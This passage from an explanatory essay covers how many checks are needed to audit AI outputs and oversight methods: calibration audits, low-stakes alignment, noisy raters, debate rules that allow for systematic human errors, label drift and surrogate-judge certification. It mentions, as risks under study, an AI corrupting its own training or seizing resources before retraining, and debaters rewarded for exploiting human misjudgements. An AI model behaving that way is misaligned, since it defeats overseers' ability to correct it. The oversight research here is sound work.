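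The proof that active querying can't go below 1/ε is sounder. In the hardest case, the model is equally confident in every answer, so its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. A developer with some other sign of likely errors can still find them faster by targeting checks, but the 3/n rule applies again when certifying that the remaining answers are clean.

Wang sums up the result as "better models are harder to audit", which is true only if the required margin of precision δ shrinks along with the error rate ε. For a fixed δ, the detection bound is about ε/δ² checks, ignoring constants. With a margin of one percentage point, that is 1,000 checks for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 200 for one that is wrong 2% of the time.

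The paper also claims that every frontier model is already too accurate for random checks to verify its calibration. The evidence doesn't support this claim, which assumes that a model with N parameters has an error rate of 1/√N, or 1.6 errors per million answers for a model with 405 billion parameters. Wang measured an error rate of 16% for Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU, about 100,000 times higher. By the paper's formula, any model with more than 14,000 parameters would be too accurate to verify (the text gives the limit as about ten million). If we use error rates directly, the same reasoning implies that MMLU's 14,000 questions are enough unless a model gets fewer than about 0.85% of them wrong. Newer models are more accurate than the ones Wang tested, but the argument has to use their measured error rates.

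### When single errors are cheap

Whether a developer needs to rule out rare errors depends on how much harm one error can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize control of resources before the retraining takes effect.

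Suppose a support chatbot starts making a mistake that costs $20 each time, and the developer checks 1% of its answers. Each mistake has a 1% chance of being checked, so on average the chatbot makes 100 mistakes, costing $2,000, by the time a check finds one. A rarer mistake takes longer to find, but the average loss is the same. If the mistake occurs in 1 in 100 answers, finding it takes 10,000 answers on average, and if it occurs in 1 in 10,000, finding it takes a million. If the developer then retrains the chatbot and the correction works, the losses stop, and the developer never has to show that the error rate was below 1 in 10,000.

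Suppose an agent manages a hospital's records, and its rare mistake is to delete them permanently. There is a 99% chance that nobody checks the first deletion, and a check afterwards wouldn't bring the records back. To be safe, the developer would have to rule out the mistake in advance. For the chance of any deletion in a million actions to be below 1%, the rate must be below 1 in 100 million, and establishing that takes 300 million checks that find no deletions. Reviewing each of the million actions before it happens would take 300 times fewer checks. Keeping a separate backup would probably take even less work, because deleted records could then be restored.

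Christiano also states the condition mathematically. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from any one of them. Over T decisions, the aim is to lose no more than about

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

compared with a system that always does what its developers want. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, that is 0.01 per decision over a million decisions and 0.001 over 100 million. If the developer checks only 1% of decisions and uses the inverse weighting described earlier, the training signal is still right on average, but the extra noise raises these figures roughly tenfold. Slow checks also raise k. If one decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, and the bound allows the system to lose all of it.

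For standard gradient training, a bound of this form has been proved only for convex loss functions, which have no misleading local minima. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice, compared with the best model that training can find, but he doesn't prove it.

He also warns that low stakes do not make a system safe if people can't understand what it is doing. A situation can get worse through thousands of small changes, none of which looks wrong to a reviewer. Retraining can't help if every change passes the checks.

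### Checks that are sometimes wrong

Random mistakes in the checks are a manageable problem. In the earlier medical example, the better answer works for 60% of patients and the other for 40%, and the learner needs about 150 checks to tell them apart. If each check independently reports the wrong outcome with probability e, the gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.2(1 − 2e). The number of checks grows as one over the square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of

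$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Chance that a check is wrong | Gap the checks show | Increase in checks | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 1 | 150 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.6 | 230 |
| 30% | 0.08 | 6.25 | 940 |
| 45% | 0.02 | 100 | 15,000 |

At 50%, no number of checks is enough.

When errors are rare, even accurate checks can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of answers are wrong and a check makes a mistake 1% of the time. In 10,000 checks, the developer will flag about ten real errors and 100 correct answers. The 3/n rule is then useless, because the checks would almost always flag some answers even if the model made no errors. The developer can remove most of the false alarms by checking the 110 flagged answers again. If the mistakes are independent, about ten real errors and one false alarm will remain.

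By the two-worlds argument, a check that shares the majority's bias returns the same results whether the majority is right or wrong, so repeating it doesn't help. Many real checks probably have a mix of independent and shared errors. Suppose all experts share a misconception on 5% of questions, and each independently makes mistakes on 10% of the rest. A single expert is wrong 14.5% of the time, a majority of three 7.7%, and a majority of eleven about 5%. Adding more experts can't reduce the error rate below 5%, because they all share the misconception.

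A developer can estimate how often experts make independent mistakes by having two of them check the same answers. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, they will disagree on 18% of answers. Shared mistakes cause no disagreement, so this estimate doesn't include them.

Asking raters how confident they are may not help either. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has raised the research question of whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve training. The extra weight could reduce noise, but it would strengthen a shared misconception if the raters were confident in their wrong answers, as the non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' study were.

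### Systematic errors in debate

In the debate training that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes, a human judge's verdict determines the debaters' rewards. If people consistently misjudge certain questions, training can reward arguments that depend on those misjudgements. Geoffrey Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), asks whether the rules of debate could account for such errors even when no one knows where they are.

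He assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions. One system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the human answers to any questions, up to a share ε of the total. If both are capable enough, Alice wins only when her argument would still hold with that many errors, wherever they occur.

Suppose Bob can overrule the human answers to at most 1% of questions (ε = 1%), and Alice has three arguments, each relying on a different type of question that makes up 0.5% of the total. Bob can overrule the answers for two of the types, so the third argument stands and Alice wins. If she has only one argument, Bob overrules the answers it relies on and she loses, even if those answers were correct. The rule protects against systematic errors, but it also rejects some true statements.

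The protection also depends on which set of questions is used to measure the share that people get wrong. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If half of the questions in debates came from that 1%, people would be wrong on at least half of the questions in debates. Irving points out that the developer can observe which questions the debaters ask, but still has to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

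A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. The reply suggests giving some questions to larger expert teams with more time. If such a team agreed with the usual judges on every one of 300 random questions, the developer could be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1%. This comparison can reveal errors that the usual judges make and the team doesn't, but not errors they share. The reply also suggests raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. This gives as much protection as possible while still allowing useful progress, but that may be less than the developer needs.

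The same reader made a more serious objection, using the example of whether a particular computer program will ever stop. Any human answers that bear on one program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob could overrule every one of them. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without human help. The reader asked whether Bob sees the question before choosing which answers to overrule. He does in the most detailed version of Irving's protocol, so the objection seems to apply. The method is more promising for claims supported by many different kinds of evidence.

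Irving has also explained why better debate rules may not be enough. Debate is a shortcut for a much larger procedure that would put every relevant question to people. If their biases would make the full procedure unsafe, a faithful shortcut is unsafe too. He is particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that debate may fail in such research because nobody has a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten studies that rely on the same flawed test of honesty may provide little more evidence than one.

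### How verified labels age

Even a correct label describes only the model and the questions at the time of the check. Training can later make a rare wrong answer common, and the users' questions and the raters can also change.

Wang gives a formula for how long an audit stays valid. If a model's calibration error can drift by λ per month and the developer can tolerate a change of δ, the audit expires after δ/λ months. For a medical model with λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, that is two months. Repeating a full calibration audit that often would take about 3,100 random checks a month at an error rate of 5%. A developer who only wants to know the error rate to within two percentage points would need about 475 checks every two months. Wang's drift rates are illustrative, so developers would have to measure the drift in their own systems.

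Old labels can also distort an estimate of the current error rate. Suppose the error rate has risen steadily from 1% to 5% over the last four months, and the developer makes 500 checks a month. An average over all four months would use 2,000 labels and have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but it would be about two points too low. The best simple average uses roughly the last 620 labels, a little over five weeks' worth, and is typically off by about one point.

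### Before relying on a surrogate

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, work out how many checks a developer needs before relying on a *surrogate*, a model that predicts the result of an expensive experiment. A chemist might use one to score a hundred candidate materials and then make only the highest-scoring one. Similarly, a developer might have a chatbot write a hundred answers and use a judge model to pick the best.

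Choosing the candidate with the highest surrogate score tends to select the surrogate's mistakes. If the surrogate badly overrates a share p of candidates, the chance that the top scorer among N is one of them can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1%, that is 9.5% with a hundred candidates and 63% with a thousand. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that at most 1% of choices from a hundred candidates are overrated. If the developer checks random candidates, this takes about 30,000 clean checks, because they have to show that p is below 0.01%. Checking only the candidates the surrogate chooses takes about 300, because these checks measure the failure rate directly.

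The number also depends on what the developer wants to guarantee. With a hundred candidates and 95% confidence, some of Ma and Zhao's results are:

| Guarantee | What to check | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of choices are badly overrated | Random candidates | 30,000 |
| At most 1% of choices are badly overrated | The surrogate's choices | 300 |
| At most 20% of choices fall below a minimum value set by the audit | The surrogate's choices | 120 |
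| At most 10% of choices miss a much better candidate | The choice and one new candidate, each time | 5,990 |

The last guarantee takes more checks because the surrogate may have rejected the better candidate. Ma and Zhao prove that no audit can provide this guarantee with substantially fewer than N/ρ checks, where ρ is the permitted failure rate. This limit applies to the last guarantee, so it doesn't conflict with the 300 checks in the second row.

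The experiments used tasks where the true value of every candidate was already known. In one, two surrogates built with the same recipe overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, so random checks could not have shown which one to trust. But when each was used to pick the best of a thousand candidates, one surrogate's pick was never overrated and the other's always was.

Ma and Zhao also show that a procedure can certify the worse candidate if a developer counts the surrogate's predictions as verified labels. Suppose two candidates are worth 0 and 1, but the surrogate predicts 1 and 0. Each repeated prediction makes the estimate look more precise, until the procedure certifies the worse candidate without any real experiments. If only real results count towards the conclusion, a bad surrogate can waste checks but can't push the rate of false certificates above the error rate the developer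 has accepted. This assumes that the experiments have no systematic error.

An audit applies to one version of the surrogate and one source of candidates. If a change in the source shifts the probability of any event by at most β, the failure rate can rise by up to Nβ, where N is the number of candidates. With a hundred candidates, a β of just 0.2% could add 20 percentage points. That is a worst case, and in one test the old guarantee held until β reached about 20%. But developers usually can't measure β, so they have to repeat the audit. Ma and Zhao found that a new audit of 120 checks gave a valid guarantee in all 24 cases where they changed the task and all 48 where they changed the source of candidates.

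Retraining the surrogate also ends the guarantee. A developer who retrained a judge a thousand times and repeated the 120-check audit each time would need 120,000 checks. Many small updates probably don't need a new audit, but the theory doesn't show which ones. The theory also covers only separate choices from a set of candidates. Ma and Zhao leave open how to certify a step of reinforcement learning, where one trusted error can affect every later decision.
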